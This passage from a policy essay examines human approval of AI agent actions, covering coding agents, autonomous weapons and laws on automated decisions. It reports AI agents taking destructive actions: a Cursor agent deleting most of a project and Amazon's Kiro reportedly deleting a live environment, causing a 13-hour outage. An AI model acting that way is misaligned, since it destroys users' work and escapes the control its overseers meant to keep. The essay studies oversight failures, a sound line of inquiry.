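A few months earlier, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) had given a more favourable account of users who stop approving each action. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of them. Among people with about 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns (continuous stretches of work), compared with about 5 per cent for new users.

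Anthropic concludes that experienced users haven't necessarily given up supervising, but let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions could rise even if nobody watched more closely. A user who approves every action can correct the agent at the next prompt, but once she has turned the prompts off, she has to interrupt the agent to correct it.

Most of the interruptions also don't look like rescues. The most common reason, in 32 per cent of cases, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. In another 17 per cent, people interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some interrupted because they already had the help they needed. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found something similar when they surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. Of the developers, 65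 per cent said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

Users do much of their correcting after the agent has finished. *SWE-chat* (2026), which studied records of real programming sessions, found that users interrupted Claude Code between 3.5 and 5.2 per cent of the time, depending on how they were working. They pushed back after about 46 per cent of prompts, mostly by asking for a correction once a turn was over. Correcting afterwards works well for a badly designed web page, which the agent can redo, but it is no use for a payment to a thief. The median turn in Anthropic's study lasted about 45 seconds, so even someone watching the screen may not have time to stop a harmful step.

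Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave their agents more freedom used more safeguards of other kinds in place of approval. They compared how much freedom developers gave agents in 11 kinds of work with how often those developers approved 7 kinds of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 comparisons, more freedom went with less review. None of the 110 comparisons between freedom and the use of safeguards was significant. The developers were describing their own habits in a survey, though, and one who glances at the screen every minute may not count that as a safeguard.

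### Damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of programming agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, and the rest described a demonstrated attack or a weakness that might lead to one. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover the files, 40 per cent described at least some permanent loss.

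User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let actions go ahead automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the action. These add up to more than 105, so at least six reports must involve both problems. Zhong and colleagues found that the model's own behaviour contributed to 168 reports, and failures in the software around it to 218. In many cases, then, user review was one of several contributing factors.

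The reports show how skipping the stop goes wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does. Zhong and colleagues counted automatic approval only where it contributed to the problem, which it did in 80 reports, about 28 per cent of the total. That share is close to the 25 per cent of Claude Code sessions that start without prompts, but the similarity doesn't show that skipping the prompts makes almost no difference. The reports cover 13 different agents, and nobody files a report about a session in which nothing went wrong.

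One user of the programming tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear away some duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. The user had a good reason to allow some deletions that day, but the protection stayed off after that reason had passed. The project might have been saved if the protection had switched itself back on after the cleanup.

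Leaving the prompts on doesn't help much if they are uninformative. A user who sees only the name of a set-up script and says yes has approved whatever is inside it. She could read the script first, but Zhong and colleagues say that some sessions involve hundreds of prompts.

### Three hours to deliver

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked people why they approved requests. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half of these said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. Respondents probably underreported their carelessness, since people don't like to admit it.

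In the interviews, one practitioner said they wouldn't read anything when facing a deadline such as "I need to deliver this in 3 hours". Another said that an agent hardly saves time if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing the same kind of request repeatedly. Designers can reduce the number of clicks, but only a manager or a customer can change a deadline.

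About three-quarters of the respondents said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write or delete something or to gain extra privileges. This is a sensible use of limited attention, provided people can tell from the prompt which requests are dangerous.

Salerno and colleagues also warn software makers not to treat repeated approval as a preference. Suppose the accounts program detects that the clerk has approved 500 payments in a row and offers to stop asking for approval, or just stops. She may have approved them because her manager was waiting. The software would then have made a permanent rule out of one afternoon's hurried approvals, without anyone at the company deciding that payments no longer needed a check.

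### Barcodes on the door frame

Hospital nurses were working around required checks long before there were AI agents. Many hospitals give nurses a scanner that reads the barcodes on a patient's wristband and on the medicine, and warns the nurse if the two don't match. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Ross Koppel and colleagues, 2008) describes 15 kinds of workaround identified in a study of five hospitals. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on carts or door frames so they could scan them without going to the bed. Nurses overrode the system's warnings for about one in ten of the medicines they recorded.

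Koppel and colleagues counted 31 kinds of reasons why nurses bypassed the scanning procedure, including smudged labels, flat batteries, failing wireless connections and wristbands that patients had soaked or chewed. When a patient is in pain and the scanner won't read the label, a nurse has to choose between following the procedure and giving the medicine on time, and giving the medicine is sometimes the right choice.

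The barcode on the door frame resembles an approval given without thought, because the computer records a successful check either way. But bypassing the scanner usually removes more protection than skipping a permission prompt. A working scanner compares the medicine with the patient even when the nurse is tired, whereas a prompt relies on someone to read it. If the user has stopped reading prompts, turning them off changes very little. The motives can also differ. A nurse may bypass the scanner for the patient's sake, while a programmer who skips prompts is usually saving his own time, sometimes at the risk of other people's data.

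### An outage at Amazon

In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that AI tools had played a part in at least two outages at AWS, Amazon's cloud division. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Amazon's programming agent Kiro make some changes in December. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, and a system that customers used was down for 13 hours.

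Amazon published a reply confirming that a December disruption had affected one service in one region, a tool that shows customers their spending. It called the disruption "user error" caused by misconfigured access controls and denied that AI was to blame. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

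Amazon also told the *Financial Times* that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before any action, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Users can change a default, so we can't tell from this whether anybody approved the deletion. It is also unclear whose mistake "user error" refers to, because the engineer who ran Kiro may not have been the person who set the permissions.

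The *Financial Times* reported that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, although such changes would normally require it. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This shows that Amazon had the power to require review, though it doesn't prove that the company was negligent not to do so earlier, because people learn from accidents. Amazon may well be right that the same thing could have happened with any tool, or by hand, but that is a better defence of Kiro than of how Amazon had set up its permissions.

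In a separate dispute about outages on its shopping website, Amazon said that its systems had allowed an engineering team's error "to have broader impact than it should have". Amazon was acknowledging two faults: the team's error and the systems' failure to limit its impact. An honest account of a skipped stop will often need to include both kinds of fault.

### Is switching it off worse than clicking "yes"?

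The person who disables a gate seems easy to blame. A clerk who misses a changed account number may have had eight seconds to look at it, but someone who changes a setting can usually take as long as he likes. He has no control when the payment goes out, but he did when he changed the setting, so we can trace responsibility back to that decision, as we do with a drunk driver who chose to drink.

An operator who skips the stop may also know the danger well. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70 per cent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who reported no such knowledge. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests.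 So "I had no idea this could happen" won't excuse most people. A programmer may have a better excuse if he knew that agents can delete files but didn't realise that permission to run Python covers deleting them.

I don't think an operator who deliberately turns off the approval prompts is worse than one who keeps them on and clicks "yes" to all of them. Both accept roughly the same risk. If anything, the first is more honest, provided he says the prompts are off, because the second creates a record of checks that never happened, and a colleague or an auditor may rely on it.

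How much protection the operator removed matters more. If he would have reviewed commands no better than Anthropic's testers, turning off the approval step lets through only about 14 more of every 100 dangerous commands, compared with 80 more if he would have caught 80.

This oddly gives a careless operator a better excuse for disabling the gate than a careful one, since the careless one can say he never read the prompts anyway. But if he could have read them and it was his job to do so, he was already at fault before he changed the settings. If there were too many to read or they told him nothing, the excuse is a good one, and we should ask who is responsible for giving him such a gate.

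An operator also needs a better reason to skip the stop when other people will bear the loss. A programmer may risk her own weekend project, but a hospital's patients haven't agreed to let her risk their records. Discouragingly, in the same survey, developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving more without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

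### When the designer shares the fault

Suppose the only fire door in a hot, airless corridor is so heavy that staff prop it open every day, even though they know what it is for. The building manager gets a weekly report that the door is propped open, and files it. If a fire spreads through the door, the staff are at fault for propping it open. So is the manager, who knew they would keep doing it and could have fitted a magnetic catch that releases when the alarm sounds.

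A company that makes AI agents is often in the manager's position. When it knows from its own data that 62 per cent of users have bypassed the prompts in some way, it can't treat the next bypass as unexpected. It also controls the design, and may even have made the bypass tempting by offering "don't ask again" in the middle of a job, when the user is most impatient.

The designer can object that a rule isn't necessarily bad just because many people get around it. Most drivers speed now and then, and we don't usually blame the speed limit. Also, in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4 per cent refused to give blanket permission, preferring to answer every request, though they may have had fewer to answer.

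A fairer test is whether a conscientious person could do the work expected of her, in the time she has, with the gate switched on. If she could, the designer has provided a workable gate, and a person who disables it has little cause to complain. Otherwise, somebody has made skipping the stop part of the job. The designer has done so if the prompts are incomprehensible or come every ten seconds regardless of the task, and her employer has done so if the gate works well for 50 payments a day and he sends her 3,600.

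The designer's share of responsibility also depends on what alternatives were available. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them, and interrupts only for sensitive access. On 112 routine tasks, it required less of the user than the usual arrangement, and the agents succeeded just as often. Once such a design is available, it is harder for designers to argue that people have to live with the prompts.

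The finance director is still responsible for his rule about known suppliers. Nobody was hurrying him through a queue, and he could have asked the clerk what she looked for when she checked a payment. She would have told him about changed account numbers. But suppose the agent could be set only to ask about every payment or to ask about none, and dozens of customers had told the vendor they chose "none" because they couldn't keep up with the requests. The vendor would then share the blame for the theft, because it could have added a setting to ask only about payments to a changed account. The director would still bear some of the blame because he chose to let the agent pay without asking.

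## Does a human decision to fire keep people responsible in war?

A lethal strike can't be undone, whereas a company that pays a thief can sometimes get the money back or claim on its insurance. The person approving a strike may have very little time, and the enemy may be working hard to fool the sensors. But a human decision may matter more in war than for a company payment, because the law of war relies on people's judgement.

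Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises the legal duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Whether five civilian deaths would be excessive depends on what the commander expects the attack to achieve, so somebody would still have to judge this even if a system identified every target correctly. If a weapon chooses its own targets, perhaps nobody makes that judgement, and Sparrow argued that nobody could then fairly be blamed for a war crime.

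### From a slogan to the UN talks

In 2013, Article 36, a British campaign group, called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. That would rule out approving a weapon once and taking no further interest, but it doesn't settle whether someone must approve every shot. Suppose a commander sends drones to destroy any radar they find in a valley that afternoon. If the whole mission counts as one attack, she judged it before launch, but if each strike counts as a separate attack, there could be a dozen that nobody judged.

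Governments have discussed the problem since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability can't pass to a machine. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has urged states to go further, by banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people and limiting where, when and for how long others can operate. These proposals don't require a person to approve every strike, so a system that automatically shoots down incoming missiles could satisfy them.

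The talks reached a partial agreement in Geneva on 21 November 2026. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that a group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters) reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Decisions under the treaty require consensus, so one country can block them.

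### What the American directive requires

The United States uses a different phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise that judgment, but it doesn't require anyone to approve each strike. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and permits such weapons subject to conditions.

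The strictest condition is a review by senior officials, once before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. The directive applies it like this:

| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | No |
| Autonomous, defending people or equipment against fast or massed attacks on the conditions below | The weapon | No |
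| Other autonomous weapons that use lethal force | The weapon | Yes, unless the deputy secretary waives it for urgent military need |

The defensive exemption requires that an operator be able to intervene and that the weapon select only objects, such as incoming missiles, as targets. The directive also requires a stop for all these weapons. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get more input from the operator.

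The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" dates from the first version of the Department of Defense's directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the 2023 revision missed an opportunity to clarify the phrase. American officials have defended its flexibility at the UN talks, arguing that different weapons and situations need different amounts of judgment, and that a person can exercise it in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. That is reasonable, but because "appropriate" can fit any arrangement, it gives an investigator little help in deciding whether a particular commander exercised enough judgment.

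The directive didn't change in 2025, and in June 2026 AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) still described the 2023 version as current. That month, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. The update was due by 3 September, but it is unclear whether the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, has issued it. The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command but doesn't specify whether the phrase about human judgement should stay.

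In April 2026 the US military revised its targeting doctrine without publishing it, and the revision suggests where policy is heading. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and future ones as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That could give the human a veto, or something weaker if the person monitoring has no time to object. A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. Both may be right, since the official was describing present practice and the doctrine's new chapter is about the future.

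The gap between what the directive allows and what the Pentagon says it does also matters to companies. AP reports that Anthropic wanted its contract to guarantee that the military wouldn't use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, insisted that the military be allowed to use it in any way the Pentagon considered lawful. A promise to stay within the law wouldn't have given Anthropic the guarantee it wanted, because existing law doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons as such.

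### Twenty seconds for each name

The best-known test case is Lavender, an Israeli military system that by all accounts left the decision to attack with people. Yuval Abraham reported on it in April 2024 in +972 Magazine, a website run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender used surveillance data to rate how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war that began in October 2023, it reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

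According to these sources, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. One said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The sources said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names, found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time, and then approved wide use of its lists.

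If these accounts are accurate, the check could catch one kind of mistake, a woman marked as a militant, but not a man wrongly marked because he shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the check barely tracked the reason that mattered, which was whether the person was a fighter.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. An officer who approved 30 names a day from a list with a 10% error rate would approve an average of three wrong names a day. He wouldn't know which three, but if he knew the error rate, he couldn't claim to be unaware that he was approving wrong names.

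The Israeli military denied the central claims, saying that it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It said that its analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definitions, and that its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected civilian harm.

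The military and Abraham's sources disagree partly about what to call the software, but the more important disagreement is about what the analysts did. The military's reply mostly describes what its rules require, while Abraham's sources describe what they and their colleagues did under pressure. Both descriptions could be true, just as the nurses in the children's wards followed the double-checking rule without making two independent checks.

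As far as is publicly known, no outside investigator has examined Lavender's records. Nobody has established how many of the 37,000 people the military attacked, how common the 20-second check was, or whether the error rate was really 10 per cent. Approving a name also wasn't necessarily the last human decision, since somebody still had to choose a bomb, a place and a time.

Abraham's sources also said that the army had accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks of the war. Later reporting supports this. In December 2024 the *New York Times* reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but maintained that its forces had acted lawfully. The newspaper's finding doesn't confirm the 20-second check, but it does show that people made some of the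 most important decisions before any individual name reached an officer's screen.

The public knows even less about individual strikes in 2026. Bloomberg mentions an American investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children, but gives no evidence that AI chose the target. Anews notes that public information often doesn't show how much people were involved in a particular attack. A military can therefore say that a human made the decision when nobody outside the military can find out what that person knew.

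### A commander is not a clerk

A commander is better placed than the accounts clerk to take responsibility for what she approves. She has trained for the decision and knows the relevant law. Her rank lets her delay an attack, and she has a duty to refuse a plainly unlawful order. Her superiors in the chain of command can demand an explanation and punish her. If she must personally decide on each attack, they know whom to ask, and so do the families of the dead, at least in principle. If a weapon chose the target itself, everyone in the chain could more easily deny responsibility by saying they had only switched it on or bought it.

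This argument is strong when the commander has really judged the attack. It doesn't show that approving a target on a screen amounts to judging it. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, say that its personnel will remain responsible for how they use AI. But an institution can't make a person blameworthy by announcing it in advance, for the same reason that commanders can't accept blame in advance for whatever a weapon does.

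Speed makes the problem worse. The new American doctrine says AI will "increase the tempo of operations". If a machine produces 100 possible targets in the time analysts once needed for one, and the number of analysts stays the same, each target gets a hundredth of the attention. A commander can slow the process, but she may have to explain to her superiors why targets are waiting. The approvals then record that a person decided on each target, even though it was the choice of pace that shaped the outcome.

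A short check can still be meaningful, though, because the time a person needs depends on what she has to find out. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm that a vehicle in an empty desert is a tank, but it's far too short to establish from phone records that a man in an apartment building is a fighter, because the decisive facts aren't on the screen.

This difference matters little under Directive 3000.09. A weapon that suggests targets to an operator counts as semi-autonomous, and is exempt from the senior review, as long as the operator retains control over which ones to engage. The directive doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons, which may exclude a separate database like the one Israel describes. An American system that worked as Abraham's sources say Lavender did could avoid the senior review because a person approved every target, even if each approval took only 20 seconds.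 The directive does require training and an interface that operators can understand, but only for weapon systems.

If Abraham's sources are right, the officer who approved each target deserves some blame, and more than a clerk who has eight seconds to approve a payment. He knew that people would die and that his review was nearly useless. The commanders who approved the lists, set the pace and decided how many civilian deaths to accept deserve more blame than he does, because they had time to consider the consequences. Naming him as the approver of each target doesn't reduce their responsibility, but it could make their responsibility easier to overlook.

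### When waiting is dangerous

Waiting for approval is usually safe when making a payment, but not when defending a ship under attack. If 12 missiles appear 20 kilometres away, travelling at 300 metres a second, they will arrive in about 67 seconds. An officer who needs 8 seconds to approve each interception can approve only 8 of the 12 before they hit. Fewer than 8 of those approvals would come in time, because the ship's own missiles also need time to reach their targets.

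This is the kind of attack for which the directive exempts defensive weapons from senior review. A human decision can also go badly wrong under such pressure. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The captain decided to fire after crew members told him that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The navy's investigation found that the ship's system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing. The navy knew that the captain had made the decision, and it didn't discipline him.

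If nobody can usefully approve each shot, most of the responsibility has to lie in the order to activate the system. That order can be a real decision. For example, a ship's captain in open water with missiles on the way knows roughly what the system will fire at, what else is in the sky, and when she will turn it off. She doesn't need to know which missile it will hit first to understand the risk she is accepting, and we can trace the result back to her.

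Her order would mean much less if she left the system on for a month beside a busy air route, or sent a weapon to search a town for armed men. Anews points out that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when or where. The more people and vehicles it could mistake for a target, and the longer it searches, the less we can infer from her order about any particular death. The ICRC's proposed limits on place and duration would therefore help keep the result within what the commander could foresee when she gave the order, as well as reduce accidents.

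The captain also has a continuing duty after she activates the system. If she learns that a delayed airliner will pass overhead and doesn't switch the system to a safer mode, she is at fault even if her original order was sensible. An operator who sees the airliner on his screen and has time to stop the shot but doesn't is also at fault.

Militaries have good reason to count delay as a risk, but they can overcorrect. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order meant to get anti-drone systems to American troops faster. The order covers permission to use a system, not each decision to fire it. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, which seems right. Anyone who rejects a request must also sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. Unless approvals require an equally careful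 explanation, officials who want to avoid trouble will tend to approve requests.

Whoever orders an autonomous weapon activated relies on what testers and engineers have told her about it, and on someone noticing if its behaviour changes. The directive requires a monitoring regime before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review can enter service. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using their projects operationally. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage and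 not all were weapons, so the answers don't show that the Pentagon is breaking its own rule. But if one of those three projects is a weapon and enters service unmonitored, the commander who activates it may be relying on test results that no longer match its behaviour.

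## Where does the law place responsibility after a person has approved?

A commander answers to her superiors and, in a serious case, to a military court. The accounts clerk is more likely to face a data protection authority, a labour inspector or someone who wants their money back. They may ask whether her approval counts as a human decision, because several laws give people extra protection against decisions a machine makes alone, or they may ask who must pay for the harm an approved action has done. Whether she approved the action carelessly can matter a great deal to one of these questions and hardly at all to the other.

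The laws on machine decisions protect people, so they generally don't cover a payment to a corporate supplier. Suppose the company buys another AI agent to check staff expense claims. The agent reports that a warehouse worker has claimed the same hotel bill twice, and proposes dismissing him. In fact, he stayed at the hotel twice, at the same price. The finance director has given the clerk the power to decide such cases, and the clerk approves the dismissal without reading the report.

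### A score can already be a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the loss of a job. A company can still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

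The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment, made it harder for companies to rely on the word "solely" by putting a person at the end of the process. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what the information was based on. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods but, citing trade secrecy, refused to reveal which factors it used and how it weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

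The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that "decision" was broad enough to include calculating a probability, and that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court added that if calculating the score didn't count as a decision, people like OQ would have no way to get an explanation. The lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and SCHUFA could explain it but would have no duty to.

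Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the result depends on a factual finding about how lenders used the scores. If banks had often lent to people with low scores, OQ might have lost. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that bank staff were careless, since careful staff would also agree with a very accurate score. But the Court only had to determine what settled the outcome, not whether anyone was careless.

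Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes the judgment to mean that human involvement made no difference, because people followed the scores anyway. The Court didn't go quite that far, because it never examined what bank staff did with each application. The case also involved two organisations, whereas the expenses agent and the clerk work for the same company. A court would therefore have to decide whether clicking "approve" without reading stops the dismissal from being "solely" automated. Under guidelines that the European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, it doesn't, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines don't bind courts, but after SCHUFA a court would probably agree with them.

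### "Meaningful" in Britain

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, puts this idea into British law. Under it, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act barely defines "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far profiling, the automated evaluation of a person, produced the decision. A minister can also declare by regulation that particular kinds of involvement are or are not meaningful. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance written with the law firm Shoosmiths, says that human review must be "more than a token gesture".

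The clerk's click would fail this test, but the consequences are milder than in the EU. A British company may let a machine decide alone, except when the decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, and in a few other cases. The company must tell the worker about the decision and let him respond, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. It could therefore remove the clerk without breaking this law, though the worker might still win a claim for unfair dismissal.

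The same section sets a much lower bar for the intelligence services than the general British test, which depends on what the person actually did. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who approves everything unread has had that opportunity, so the decisions she approves are not entirely automated.

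### California asks for analysis and corroboration

California addresses the question in both privacy law and employment law. From 1 January 2027, businesses covered by the state's privacy act will have new duties for automated decisions, according to DLA Piper's *CCPA 2025 updated regulations* (2025). The duties apply when technology replaces, or substantially replaces, a human decision about something important, such as a job or a loan.

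According to the National Law Review, a person must know how to interpret the technology's output, "review and analyze" it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision to count as involved. The clerk has the authority and may well know how to read the agent's report, but she didn't analyse anything.

Critics thought this definition was too weak. They argued that people rely too much on automated systems and asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to require enough time and resources for each review. In *FSOR Appendix B*, which contains its replies to public comments, the agency rejected the change as unnecessary, saying that the duty to analyse already includes "devoting the necessary time and resources". The agency also rejected a looser rule proposed by some businesses, under which a reviewer had to be able to analyse the output when appropriate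 but didn't have to review every result.

Under the agency's interpretation, a clerk with eight seconds for each case wouldn't count as involved even if she spent all eight reading. But this interpretation appears in a reply to a comment, not in the regulation, so a court might give it less weight. Critics also warned that companies would add a token reviewer to escape the rules, as they said businesses had done under New York City's law on hiring software. The agency rightly answered that a company can't exempt itself just by declaring that a person was involved, but someone still has to discover that the declaration was false.

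The employment law is SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), from 1 July 2027 an employer may not "rely solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer who relies primarily on one must "direct a human to corroborate the decision". If the human can't corroborate the system's output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use that output. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the result.

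Corroborating a decision takes more than approving it, because the reviewer has to look for and find something that supports it. An employer might argue that it complied by telling her to corroborate, since the law requires it to "direct" her, but the written notice would be false if she hadn't corroborated the decision.

The corroboration can still be weak, because the reviewer may use the same data as the system. If the clerk opens the expense records and sees two claims for the same amount at the same hotel, she may conclude that the agent was right. An earlier version of the bill, described in an analysis from the California Legislature, would have required an "independent investigation", which might have led her to call the hotel or ask the worker. The enacted version lets her do either, but doesn't require it.

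The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, although the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can also sue for other remedies, including punitive damages. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that legislators removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages themselves. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) explains that the law is also narrower than a bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, which would have covered hiring and promotion too.

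SB 947 usefully shifts the burden of proof to the employer once someone has shown that it used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision. The employer must then prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. A log with the clerk's name and a time won't prove that she corroborated anything, so the employer has a reason to record what she looked at and how long she took.

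### The same click under five tests

| Rule | What the person must do | Does the unread click count? | What follows for the dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Make the decision more than "solely" automated | Probably not | Unlawful unless an exception applies |
| UK general rule | Be involved in a "meaningful" way | No | Usually allowed, with safeguards for the worker |
| UK intelligence services | Have an "opportunity" to intervene | Yes | The rules on automated decisions don't apply |
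| California privacy rules | Understand, analyse and be able to change the result | No | Notice, access and opt-out duties apply |
| California SB 947 | Corroborate the result | No | The employer has broken the law |

These tests are stricter than the popular idea that any human in the loop is enough. But under the GDPR, the British rules and California's privacy rules, genuine human involvement removes the protection they offer. Suppose the clerk spends five minutes on the report and makes an honest mistake about the hotel bills. Her involvement probably counts, so the worker loses the special rights he would have had if nobody had reviewed it. He may have other rights under employment law, but under these rules he is worse off than someone dismissed by a machine alone.

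That trade would be fair if reviewers nearly always caught the mistake, but the experiments on catch rates suggest that they often don't. The tests measure what the reviewer did, not whether she was right, which is what the worker cares about. SB 947 handles this better because the employer must still give the worker a notice and a description of his data after a person has corroborated the decision.

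### What the AI Act requires before anyone clicks

The EU's AI Act places duties on the people who build and run a system, and these apply before anyone approves an action. Its duties on human oversight cover "high-risk" systems, which include those meant for decisions about dismissing workers or granting credit. The expenses agent would probably be high-risk if its maker intends it for dismissals. The invoice agent probably isn't, because paying suppliers is not on the Act's list.

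Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe the oversight requirement in Article 14 as a way to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. The article doesn't generally require an approval gate. Except for face matches, which two people must confirm, a company can choose another form of oversight if that form suits the risk.

Article 14 is mainly about the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must supply it in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its abilities and limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

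Article 14 places the duty on the provider because the provider decides what the clerk sees. It does not make her personally liable for being biased. If the screen shows a green tick and the words "fraud confirmed", she would need unusual determination to open the receipts. If the provider instead showed her the two hotel bills side by side with their dates, she would see at once that they were for different nights. A line telling her to be careful would probably help much less, judging by Skitka's experiments.

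Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the system's logs for at least six months. The Act sets no minimum time for a review. A regulator could reasonably say that a clerk with 3,600 requests a day lacks the necessary support, but the finance director could reply that he trained her, gave her the authority and followed the provider's instructions.

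These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, part of the EU's "Digital Omnibus", has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as employment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

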